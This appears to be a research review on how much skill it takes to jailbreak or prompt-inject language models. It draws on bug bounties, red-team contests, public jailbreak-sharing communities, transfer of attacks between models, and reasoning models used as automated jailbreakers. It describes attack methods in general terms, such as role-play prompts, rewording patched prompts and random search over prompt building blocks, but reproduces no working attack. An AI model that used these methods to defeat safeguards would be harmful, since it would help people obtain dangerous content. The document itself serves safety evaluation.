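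With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3, so the Arena does not rule out a strong link between capability and resistance. A link is also harder to detect among targets of similar ability, and the Arena compared leading models with one another, while the capability-gap study included some very weak ones.

Comparing individual models gives a better reason to doubt that capability is the main cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 per cent on Kimi. Within a single company's family of models, the more capable ones did seem more resistant. Attacks succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 per cent on the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent on Opus 4.5, the most capable. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that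 a model's family and the way its developer trained it matter more than its general capability. The organisers had asked developers to switch off their extra filters, so filters should not explain the differences.

Gray Swan's earlier contest led to a similar conclusion. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports some tendency for more capable models to be less vulnerable, but "minimal to no consistent correlation" when the researchers looked at individual models. Kurakin and colleagues note that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do well on standard capability tests, yet even the weakest attacker broke all three in more than 90 per cent of scenarios.

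In the capability-gap study, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small and now old models, had almost the same exam scores, 21 and 22 per cent. For an attacker with the same score as its target, the fitted curves predict a success rate of about 2 per cent on Llama and 54 per cent on Vicuna. The Llama figure is only approximate because the curve fits Llama 2 badly, but all three Llama 2 models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to safety training so cautious that the models sometimes refused harmless requests. Vicuna had very little safety training.

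Developers can therefore make a model much harder to attack without making it more capable, or release a very capable model that beginners can break. The skill an attacker needs in a few years will depend on that choice at least as much as on the model's exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues partly agree, since they expect human red teaming to decline sooner if future models have safeguards as strong as the early Llama models had.

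A single model can also be harder to attack in some uses than in others. In the Arena, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2 per cent of the time when it operated a computer through its screen and 8.9 per cent when it used tools such as email. Across all the models, however, attacks succeeded more often against tool use than against computer use. One difficulty score per model, as in the simple formula, is therefore too crude to estimate how much skill a particular attack requires.

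Kurakin and colleagues write that human red teaming in the Arena is close to saturation, because recent Gemini models and some Claude models resist more than 99 per cent of the attacks. But people wrote those attacks against other models, and developers have received Arena data to improve their defences. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. New attacks by skilled people on current models would be a much better test of what human skill can still achieve than replaying old ones.

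## What bug bounties and invited experts achieve against strong safeguards

Some developers pay people to write new attacks on their best-protected models, mostly to test whether the models will answer requests about biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic has published the most about the results. Its Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that check users' messages and the protected model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. One classifier reads each answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off partway. The skill-difficulty model predicts that few people will succeed against targets this hard, and that most who do will be skilled.

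### The invited bounty

For the first bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. An AI model, Claude 3 Opus, scored the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic chose the highest scorers. (It recruited six people in other ways.)

Most of those invited said they had jailbroken models before, and "a non-trivial proportion" were full-time bug-bounty hunters. The group also included university professors, contractors and "motivated newcomers". Since skill counted towards admission, even the newcomers were probably better than most beginners. The paper does not compare the newcomers' results with those of the professionals.

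Of the 405, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total over two months (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each. The researchers based this estimate on usage logs and the hours that 69 participants reported, and they warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

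Participants had to find one method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an AI grader found that it contained at least half as much key information as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Participants knew how the defence was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got the model to answer.

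Participants sent in 113 reports, of which 85 were valid. No report answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant's combined reports answered more than six.

One report seemed at first to have succeeded on everything. The researchers then found a software fault that let the model generate up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier raised an alarm. They excluded the report, which is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but a criminal could have used the same fault.

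The grader's scores were probably too high. Many of the highest-scoring answers were long and responded to a vaguer, more innocent version of the question. The researchers read some of these answers and judged them much less useful than the scores implied.

The defence was also too strict to sell, because it would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The bounty therefore showed that Anthropic could build a defence that was very hard to jailbreak, but not yet that it could make one practical to use in a product.

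To see what the classifiers added, the researchers sent a random tenth of the participants' prompts to versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on inputs | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on inputs and outputs | 0.5% |

The same people wrote the prompts in every row, so differences in skill cannot explain the drop from 14 to 0.5 per cent. But they were trying to get past the classifiers, and they often changed the question so much that even a model without safeguards gave little useful help. Against a model with only refusal training, they would probably have written more direct prompts and succeeded more often.

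### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its post on *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the task and had more than 300,000 chat interactions.

Nobody passed all eight levels until the sixth day, and four entries had done so by the end of the seventh. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, had the only clear universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered Hunter Senft-Grupp's method borderline, because it required feeding the model parts of one answer and adapting the prompt for some of the other questions. Valen Tagliabue, who finished first, and Andres Aldana passed every level without a universal jailbreak. The four entries received $55,000 in total.

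If each of the four entries had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing on the last two would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1 per cent. Success therefore probably depended on several days of work rather than a lucky attempt. The prizes may also have contributed, since Anthropic only announced them on 5 February.

Very little is public about the winners' backgrounds. Anthropic gives their names but not their occupations or experience. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* quotes Asanova on "the intricacies of transformer architectures", the type of neural network behind these models. That suggests some technical knowledge, but a single remark is weak evidence.

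Even the number of entrants is uncertain. Anthropic's post reports that 339 people tried to jailbreak the system, but a chart caption gives 339 as the number who passed the first question. Either everyone passed that question or the total excludes those who failed. If it excludes them, the missing people were probably the least skilled, and less than the apparent 1.2 per cent of entrants passed every level.

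### An open crowd and a vetted group

The result is only weak evidence that the open crowd in the demonstration was better than the vetted group in the bounty, even though only the crowd found a universal jailbreak. If each of the bounty's 183 active participants had a 1.6 per cent chance of success, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all of them failed. The bounty's result is therefore compatible with any success rate up to about 1.6 per cent, which includes the demonstration's rate of 0.3 per cent of counted entrants.

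Comparing hours of work leads to the same conclusion. The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, and at that rate, 4,720 hours would produce none about 28 per cent of the time.

The tasks also differed. The demonstration had fewer questions, all from one field, and an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to test an answer by following it, which is much slower. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

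### Four later versions

In 2025 Anthropic opened another bounty, for an unreleased update to its classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then published bounty results for four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and participants again had to get the model to answer eight questions. The researchers call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of them that are at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

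| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight questions | Hours reported by the finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average, for the four |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100, for the one |
| Two stages, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average, for the five |
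| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The production version first checks the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute. It refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic, so the complaint about the 2025 prototype no longer applies.

High-risk vulnerabilities fell from about one per 53,000 attempts on the first version to one in 198,000 on the last. The trend is encouraging, but it rests on very few vulnerabilities. If the production version had been no stronger than the first, we would expect three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. On the same assumption, the chance that no jailbreak would answer all eight questions is about 32 per cent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also changed the questions, rewards and instructions along the way, and the versions guarded different Claude models.

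Anthropic says in its summary of the paper that no red teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak for the production version, but whether this is true depends on the definition. A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a field. The one high-risk vulnerability yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it seems to meet that definition, though not the stricter test of all eight.

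The hours in the table exclude participants who failed. The person who found the vulnerability in the production version reported 30 hours of work, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure is more useful for judging the risk from one very capable attacker, while the total is a better guide to how much effort a mixed group of bounty hunters needs for each discovery.

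Participants averaged about 114 attempts an hour over those 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. Some must have used scripts or pasted in prepared text, so the bounty tested persistence as well as skill.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* does not report how many people took part or what experience they had, so readers cannot calculate a solve rate or compare beginners with experts. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without getting it to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, but the paper says they needed "substantial effort and automated tools".

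A bounty can therefore draw more than half a million attempts and still miss a jailbreak that better attackers can find. The paper does not identify these experts or report how long they took. It credits the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI with testing various versions.

### Bounties with private results

Since then, outsiders have been able to learn less. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is a permanent programme on HackerOne that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak on a set of biology questions. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers. They may say that they take part, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or to identify another participant.

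OpenAI has run a similar series of bounties. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to find one prompt that made ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks for its user, answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set the same challenge for GPT-5 and asked for the same kinds of people. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) lists prizes of $25,000 for the first prompt that got all ten questions answered and $10,000 for the first team that got them answered with several prompts.

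For GPT-5.5, OpenAI cut the challenge to five questions and kept the same top prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) says the company invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also considered new applications. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the challenge into a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

OpenAI appears not to have published how many people entered any of these bounties, how experienced they were or how many won. The non-disclosure terms for the GPT-5.5 bounty cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Outsiders therefore cannot tell why OpenAI doubled the reward. It may have wanted to attract better attackers after nobody won, or to find more jailbreaks to fix after some people did.

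There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but they do not apply to a count of how many people tried and how many succeeded.

### Conflicting claims about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. The security expert Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction lasted only days. Anthropic disputed at least one jailbreak claim, saying that the researcher's demonstration had not bypassed the classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026).

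In response to another report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model, so Anthropic disabled it for everyone. Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that the government had shown it evidence only of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find.

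Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the report for Anthropic without pay, said it described IT experts working on deliberately insecure code. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it, and the experts then took several manual steps to turn the result into test scripts. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work.

Whether or not this counts as a jailbreak, it took little jailbreaking skill, although the later steps required some knowledge of security. A model can resist every known universal jailbreak and still give limited help when a request is simply reworded, though headlines often call both "jailbreaks".

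After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic announced a new HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reports that the company is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. In the draft that Anthropic published, reviewers score each jailbreak separately for:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
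- breadth, or how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to use it once they know the method;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

This scoring separates jailbreaking skill from subject knowledge more clearly than the published bounties do. For example, a jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if only a security expert could tell its good answers from its bad ones. It scores zero on discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted person found it and kept it secret. If Anthropic published these scores for the reports it receives, even without the jailbreaks, outsiders would learn much more about the skill each jailbreak required.

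### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The best public figures on how long experts take to jailbreak a model come from a government red team at the UK AI Security Institute. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk Davies gave after the release of GPT-5, describes the team's two years of work on universal jailbreaks. The team had tested systems from most of the leading developers, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, and had jailbroken every model it tried.

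However, the time needed for a jailbreak had risen sharply. Davies compares two models released six months apart. The team jailbroke the first in about 10 minutes and the second in more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

On the first model, the team used a public attack it already knew, so most of the 10 minutes went to applying it. A beginner who had found the same attack online might not have taken much longer. The second model took specialists with two years of practice most of a working day, and nothing in the talk suggests that a beginner could have done it. If these two models are typical, skill came to matter much more within six months.

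But two models are a small sample, and Davies calls the number of hours a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the team's tools and on luck, and it leaves out the time spent developing methods on earlier models.

The stronger protection also covered only a narrow set of requests. On one model, the team needed about five hours to jailbreak it for requests about biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The newest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted work by developers rather than to more capable models, and the results from Gray Swan's contests support this explanation.

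These figures are compatible with the 27 to 100 hours that Anthropic's successful bounty hunters reported. The institute's team was more practised, and the two groups worked on different questions and probably had different rules for success. Together, the figures show that breaking a strong safeguard can take a skilled person anywhere from a day to a few weeks of work, but they don't show how long an unskilled person would need.

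Davies expects both sides to keep improving, because the team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences got better. The newest model named in the talk is GPT-5, so the team's record of success against every model does not cover Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. In FAR.AI's tests, none of the 1,500 prepared attacks worked on either of those models, but people who can adapt their approach over several days might do better.

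### What an unclaimed prize shows

If a bounty participant reports a universal jailbreak after 30 hours, the developer knows that at least one person outside the company can find one in about that time. The developer learns much less from an unclaimed prize, because that outcome depends on who entered and how hard they tried.

A professional will enter only if the expected winnings exceed the value of the time, or

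*q* × *R* > *h* × *w*,

where *q* is the chance of winning, *R* the reward, *h* the hours required and *w* what the person could earn per hour elsewhere. Suppose someone who earns $100 an hour expects to need 100 hours. With a reward of $25,000, entering makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above 40 per cent. A reward of $50,000 lowers this to 20 per cent. OpenAI's $25,000 went only to the first successful prompt, which reduced the chance of winning for everyone who thought a competitor might be faster.

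Anthropic's first bounty paid poorly, at about $20 an hour on average ($95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours), and most participants presumably earned nothing. Many probably took part out of interest rather than for the money. A government or criminal group that badly wanted a jailbreak could pay several specialists a salary for months, and a prize of this size doesn't test what such a team could do.

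Confidentiality agreements also affect who enters. Some of the best-known jailbreakers publish their methods for recognition, which the agreements forbid. A criminal with a working method may also prefer to keep it. But bounties can make jailbreaking easier than it is in real use. Anthropic's participants got free access, feedback on their answers and, in the later versions, the grading criteria. They also had no reason to worry about losing their accounts.

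### Whether open entry tests amateurs

Most of these programmes provide little evidence about amateurs, because vetting selects skilled people and prizes attract them. OpenAI looked for people with experience in relevant fields, and Anthropic chose applicants for its first bounty partly for skill. If a model withstands such a group, amateurs will probably find it hard to jailbreak too, unless they borrow someone else's method. But if an expert succeeds, we learn almost nothing about whether an amateur could have.

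The public demonstration is the best evidence against the idea that ordinary enthusiasts can easily jailbreak a strongly safeguarded system. Anyone could enter without applying, and entrants spent an average of 11 hours each, but only four entries passed all eight levels. If an ordinary enthusiast could have jailbroken the system in that time, far more would have passed. A large open event can therefore show that a safeguard is not easy to break. A bounty limited to experts can't show this if one of them wins.

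Open entry is much less useful for detecting rare successes by amateurs. Suppose 100 of the 339 counted entrants were true beginners and none of them passed every level. Their real success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean about 300 successes if 10,000 similar people tried. Entrants are also likely to be keener than most amateurs.

Anthropic has not published the experience of the 339 participants, so outsiders cannot tell how many were beginners. Its first bounty should be easier to analyse, because applicants stated their experience on the form and Anthropic knows how many questions each got the model to answer. Even a small table of results for newcomers, hobbyists and full-time bounty hunters would be the first direct comparison of its kind on a strongly protected model.

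## How shared jailbreaks and AI attackers replace personal skill

An amateur who couldn't jailbreak a model alone can copy a method from someone who can. A skilled person finds the method and posts it or passes it to friends. Until the developer notices and blocks it, anyone who finds it can paste it in without understanding why it works.

### Lifetime and reach

A copier's chances depend on how many working methods are in circulation and how likely the copier is to come across one. Suppose people publish λ new methods for a model each month, each method works for *L* months after publication, and an amateur hears of a fraction *r* of them. On average, the amateur then knows λ × *r* × *L* working methods at any given time. If methods appear independently of one another, the chance of knowing at least one is

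1 − exp(−λ*rL*).

As an invented example, suppose one new jailbreak method appears each month and an amateur learns of one in five. If each method works for three months, the amateur has a 45 per cent chance of knowing one that works. If the developer blocks each method within a week, the chance drops to 4.5 per cent. The formula behind these figures does not include the amateur's skill. Halving the time each method works protects a model exactly as much as halving the share of methods the amateur learns of.

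A jailbreak method can help amateurs only during the time it still works after publication. If its finder keeps it private for six months, it may work for a long time without helping any amateurs.

### Who shared jailbreaks in 2023

The most detailed record of public jailbreak sharing covers ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The prompts came from 803 accounts.

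Most of these prompts came from many contributors rather than a few experts. Of the 803 accounts, 632 (79 per cent) shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average, or about 250 in total, which is 18 per cent of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

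Shen and colleagues conclude that most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. That is probably right, but someone who posted once may have copied the prompt from another site or changed a few words rather than inventing it.

The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 families. About nine in ten were small, with fewer than nine prompts each. On average, a small family involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while a large one involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Many people were therefore posting variations on a few popular ideas. A single person could have started each one, though the data cannot show who did.

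New jailbreaks took weeks to spread. The earliest prompt in the best-known family, which asks ChatGPT to play a character without rules, appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. On average, prompts appeared on websites 23 days later than on Reddit and Discord. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because the people sharing it had asked others not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. During that time, people who had been given the prompts could use them without knowing how to write a jailbreak.

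Some websites also helped visitors choose a jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024 and let users vote prompts up if they worked and down if they failed. Visitors could take the top-ranked prompt without being able to judge prompts themselves. But votes accumulated, so a prompt that had stopped working could stay near the top unless earlier voters came back and changed their votes.

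### How long a shared prompt keeps working

Shen and colleagues found that one of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. This figure shows only how long people could find the prompt, though it is sometimes misread as how long the prompt kept working.

The researchers tested 55 jailbreak prompts from the 11 largest families, combining each with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited. On GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 69 per cent of the time on average, and the best one almost always did. Five prompts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 69 per cent average overstates what the jailbreaks added, because some questions asked for things like legal opinions or political campaign material, which the models often provided without a jailbreak.

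On 6 November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, and 39 of the 55 prompts fell below a 10 per cent success rate, so they rarely worked for anyone who had copied them. The researchers then changed some of the words in the most effective prompts.

| Words changed | Success rate on the new version |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| 1% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 85.7% |

OpenAI's new safeguard evidently depended heavily on the original wording. The average jailbreak in the collection was 555 tokens long, or roughly 400 words, so changing 10 per cent of it means changing about 40 words. That takes patience but no understanding of why the prompt works. In 2023, a patch could therefore stop people who copied a prompt exactly but not those who reworded it.

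Some developers now seem to do better than this. When Timm and colleagues assembled their attacks for FAR.AI in 2026, they rewrote most of the public techniques instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts. They did not test exact copies, so this expectation is unconfirmed. The rewritten techniques still produced no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that these models' safeguards respond to more than familiar wording.

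A new version can also block jailbreaks in one field but not in others. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. An old jailbreak might therefore stop working for one purpose but still work for another.

No published study appears to have tracked how long shared jailbreaks keep working on models from 2026. Without that data, nobody can put a realistic value of *L* into the formula.

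### Sharing since 2025

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo and Castro Fernandez, 2025) analysed more than 2 million real conversations with chatbots. Jailbreak attempts, even those from communities devoted to jailbreaking, were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations by measures such as variety of vocabulary and how much the text could be compressed. Over time, the attempts did not become more complex, while the models' answers became less toxic.

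Creo and Castro Fernandez think human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks can get. Their results suggest that most jailbreakers write fairly ordinary text, but simple text can contain a clever idea. Each use of a copied prompt also adds to the count, so we can learn little from an average over millions of conversations about the few people who invent new methods.

In December 2025, Reddit banned its main forum for sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. The forum already had about 13,000 members in 2023, so the ban presumably reduced the reach of new jailbreaks for a while. But it may also have kept them working for longer, because developers can read a public forum too and may take longer to notice a method that moves to a private group.

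People who share jailbreaks also teach each other. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied communities that create sexual images of real people without their consent. Users of a 4chan thread discussed jailbroken general-purpose models and model variants that anyone can download. Two groups, "Genners" and "Educators", dominated the sharing there. On Reddit, most of the sharing came from people promoting commercial tools. Someone without skill could therefore learn from others on 4chan or buy a tool promoted on Reddit.

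Cybercriminals have long bought skills they lack. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how beginners in the 1990s used tools written by others with little idea of how they worked. Sellers later found it more profitable to rent out access to a tool, with support included, than to sell the tool itself. Shen and colleagues saw an early version of this for jailbreaks in 2023, when users began to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a service.

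Hughes, Collier and Thomas found little sign that jailbroken models had turned beginners into criminals. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and most of those who adopted AI used mainstream products rather than ones made for criminals. The researchers also found encouraging evidence that safeguards were limiting new harms. Many would-be hackers can already borrow a hacking tool that works, so they have less need for a shared jailbreak.

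Forum posts are weak evidence about people who keep quiet, and the study deliberately leaves out organised crime groups and governments. The study is still a useful check on the assumption that amateurs will use a shared jailbreak just because they can find one.

### Why borrowed attacks work best on weaker models

A borrower also benefits when an attack found on one model works on others. Dziemian and colleagues measured this transfer after the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. They ran 2,679 of the successful attacks once each against all 13 models in the contest and two others. The sample included at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. These attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, but they provide the best recent data on how human-written attacks transfer between leading models.

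| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | more than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The 44 attacks that had broken Opus, the most robust model in the contest, worked about half the time or more when rerun on nearly every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, never worked on Opus. Qwen was the easiest target in these reruns, though in the contest itself attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

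Dziemian and colleagues think an attack that overcomes strong safety training must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, one that other models share. Attacks on weaker models can rely on simpler tricks that better-trained models have learned to resist. The skill-difficulty model doesn't include causes, but it predicts the same pattern, since an attack strong enough for a hard target should also work on an easy one.

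Part of the difference may come from the scenarios. Contestants broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and those were probably among the easier ones. If so, the 44 attacks look more powerful than they are, because the researchers reran them only on easier scenarios. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, so some attacks were not independent discoveries. A fairer test would compare attacks from strong and weak models on the same scenarios.

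Whether a borrowed attack works depends heavily on the target model. Across the whole collection, 53 per cent of the attacks worked on Qwen and 2.5 per cent on Opus. The Opus figure is about 67 successes, and between 22 and 44 of these must have come from the attacks that had already broken Opus. Attacks found on other models therefore worked on Opus about 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

Borrowing attacks instead of starting from scratch also raises the success rate by more percentage points on a weak model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 per cent of attempts in the contest succeeded, compared with 45 per cent of the collected attacks. On Opus, the success rate went from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent. Both rates rose about fivefold, but the gain was more than 36 percentage points on Gemini and two on Opus.

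To break a weaker model, an amateur can use a successful attack from almost anyone. To break the strongest model, an amateur needs one of the rare attacks that experts found on it. Those are the hardest to get because developers pay for them, forbid the finders to publish them, and have a strong incentive to patch them first.

Developers may also fail to patch attacks that transfer from another company's models. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the Arena attacks on its own models and on open ones, so a company would not learn from this data about an attack that had so far broken only a rival's model, even though the attack might well work on its own. However, some newer models are much harder to break with old attacks. Only 16 per cent of the collected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

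### What the expert added to public techniques

If most useful techniques are public, an expert's remaining advantage is in choosing and combining them. FAR.AI's comparison of one experienced red-teamer with random search isolates this advantage because both drew on the same 67 building blocks.

The expert's attacks had a higher average success rate on every model, and the gains were generally largest where random attacks already did well. To see whether the expert had found different weaknesses, Timm and colleagues looked at the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five harmful fields. They ranked the combinations by each method's success rate and calculated Spearman's correlation,

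ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a combination's two ranks and *n* is the number of combinations. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The result was 0.93, so a combination's position typically differed by only about one place between the two rankings.

Part of this apparently very strong agreement could come from an overall difference between the two models. If one model was easier to break than the other in all five fields, the correlation would average 0.76 even if the two methods' rankings of the fields within each model were unrelated. The comparison also covers only ten combinations. And because both methods used the same building blocks, the expert had no chance to invent a technique that would have exposed a new kind of weakness.

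Much of the expert's knowledge in this test could fit on a short list. The five building blocks that the expert favoured most, relative to random selection, all raised the success rate. The researchers found this by comparing random attacks that included a given building block with those that did not. Someone with no feel for jailbreaking could run the same comparison and use the building blocks that raised the success rate most.

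Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and its collection of building blocks, which specialists spent time preparing. An amateur without them would need more than this money. The expert's jailbreaks were more useful to someone reusing them, because many more of them worked in three or more fields, while those from random search tended to work in only one.

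The experiment left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. According to Timm and colleagues, these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where prepared attacks stop making progress, but they cost much more to run. Adjusting attacks this way used to require a person or complicated software.

### Reasoning models as jailbreakers

A reasoning model, which works through a problem in a private draft before it answers, can now do some of this adjusting. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four such models to get another model to answer a harmful request. Each attacker planned its own approach and had ten turns of conversation, with no further human help. The tests covered 70 requests and nine target models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

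The reported overall success rate of 97.14 per cent means that 68 of the 70 requests got a fully harmful answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. If each conversation had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, about 98 per cent of requests would succeed at least once in 36 conversations. The figures for individual targets imply that at least 10 per cent of the conversations succeeded, but a user with one attacker and one target should not expect a success rate close to 97 per cent.

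The results varied greatly with the attacking and target models. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90 per cent of the requests against at least one target, and Qwen3 235B on 13 per cent. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target or mixed up its role. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to 90 per cent of the requests for at least one attacker, GPT-4o to 61 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3 per cent, or two requests out of 70.

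When the researchers sent the requests without any persuasion, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to only three. The attackers clearly made a difference, although they had four conversations of ten turns each, while the researchers sent each plain request only once.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and accessible to non-experts. A script can replace a person's patience by repeating attempts, and a reasoning model can also replace some of the judgement about what to try next. But no amateurs took part in the study, so it cannot show how much an AI attacker would help them.

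All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, but more recent results follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind tested Gemini agents that broke weaker models almost every time but had much less success against Gemini 4 Argon. So far, AI attackers, like borrowed jailbreaks, seem to help amateurs most on models that were already fairly easy to break.

### What the human operator still does

The AI attackers in the study worked without supervision, but Hagendorff and colleagues had given them an instruction refined through "extensive pretesting". It listed strategies and explained how to build up to the harmful request and how to respond to refusals. The attackers mostly used the listed strategies and showed little creativity beyond them. Much of the jailbreaking skill therefore came from the researchers, although an amateur could copy their instruction as easily as any other shared prompt.

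The operator also has to pick an attacking model that is capable and will not refuse. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that a jailbreak had worked, raised ethical objections and withdrew from the conversation. In the capability-gap study, the researchers retrained their attacking models to remove such refusals, which most amateurs could not do. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend that developers train their models to refuse to jailbreak others. That could make suitable attackers harder to find, but it would not affect open models that someone has already retrained.

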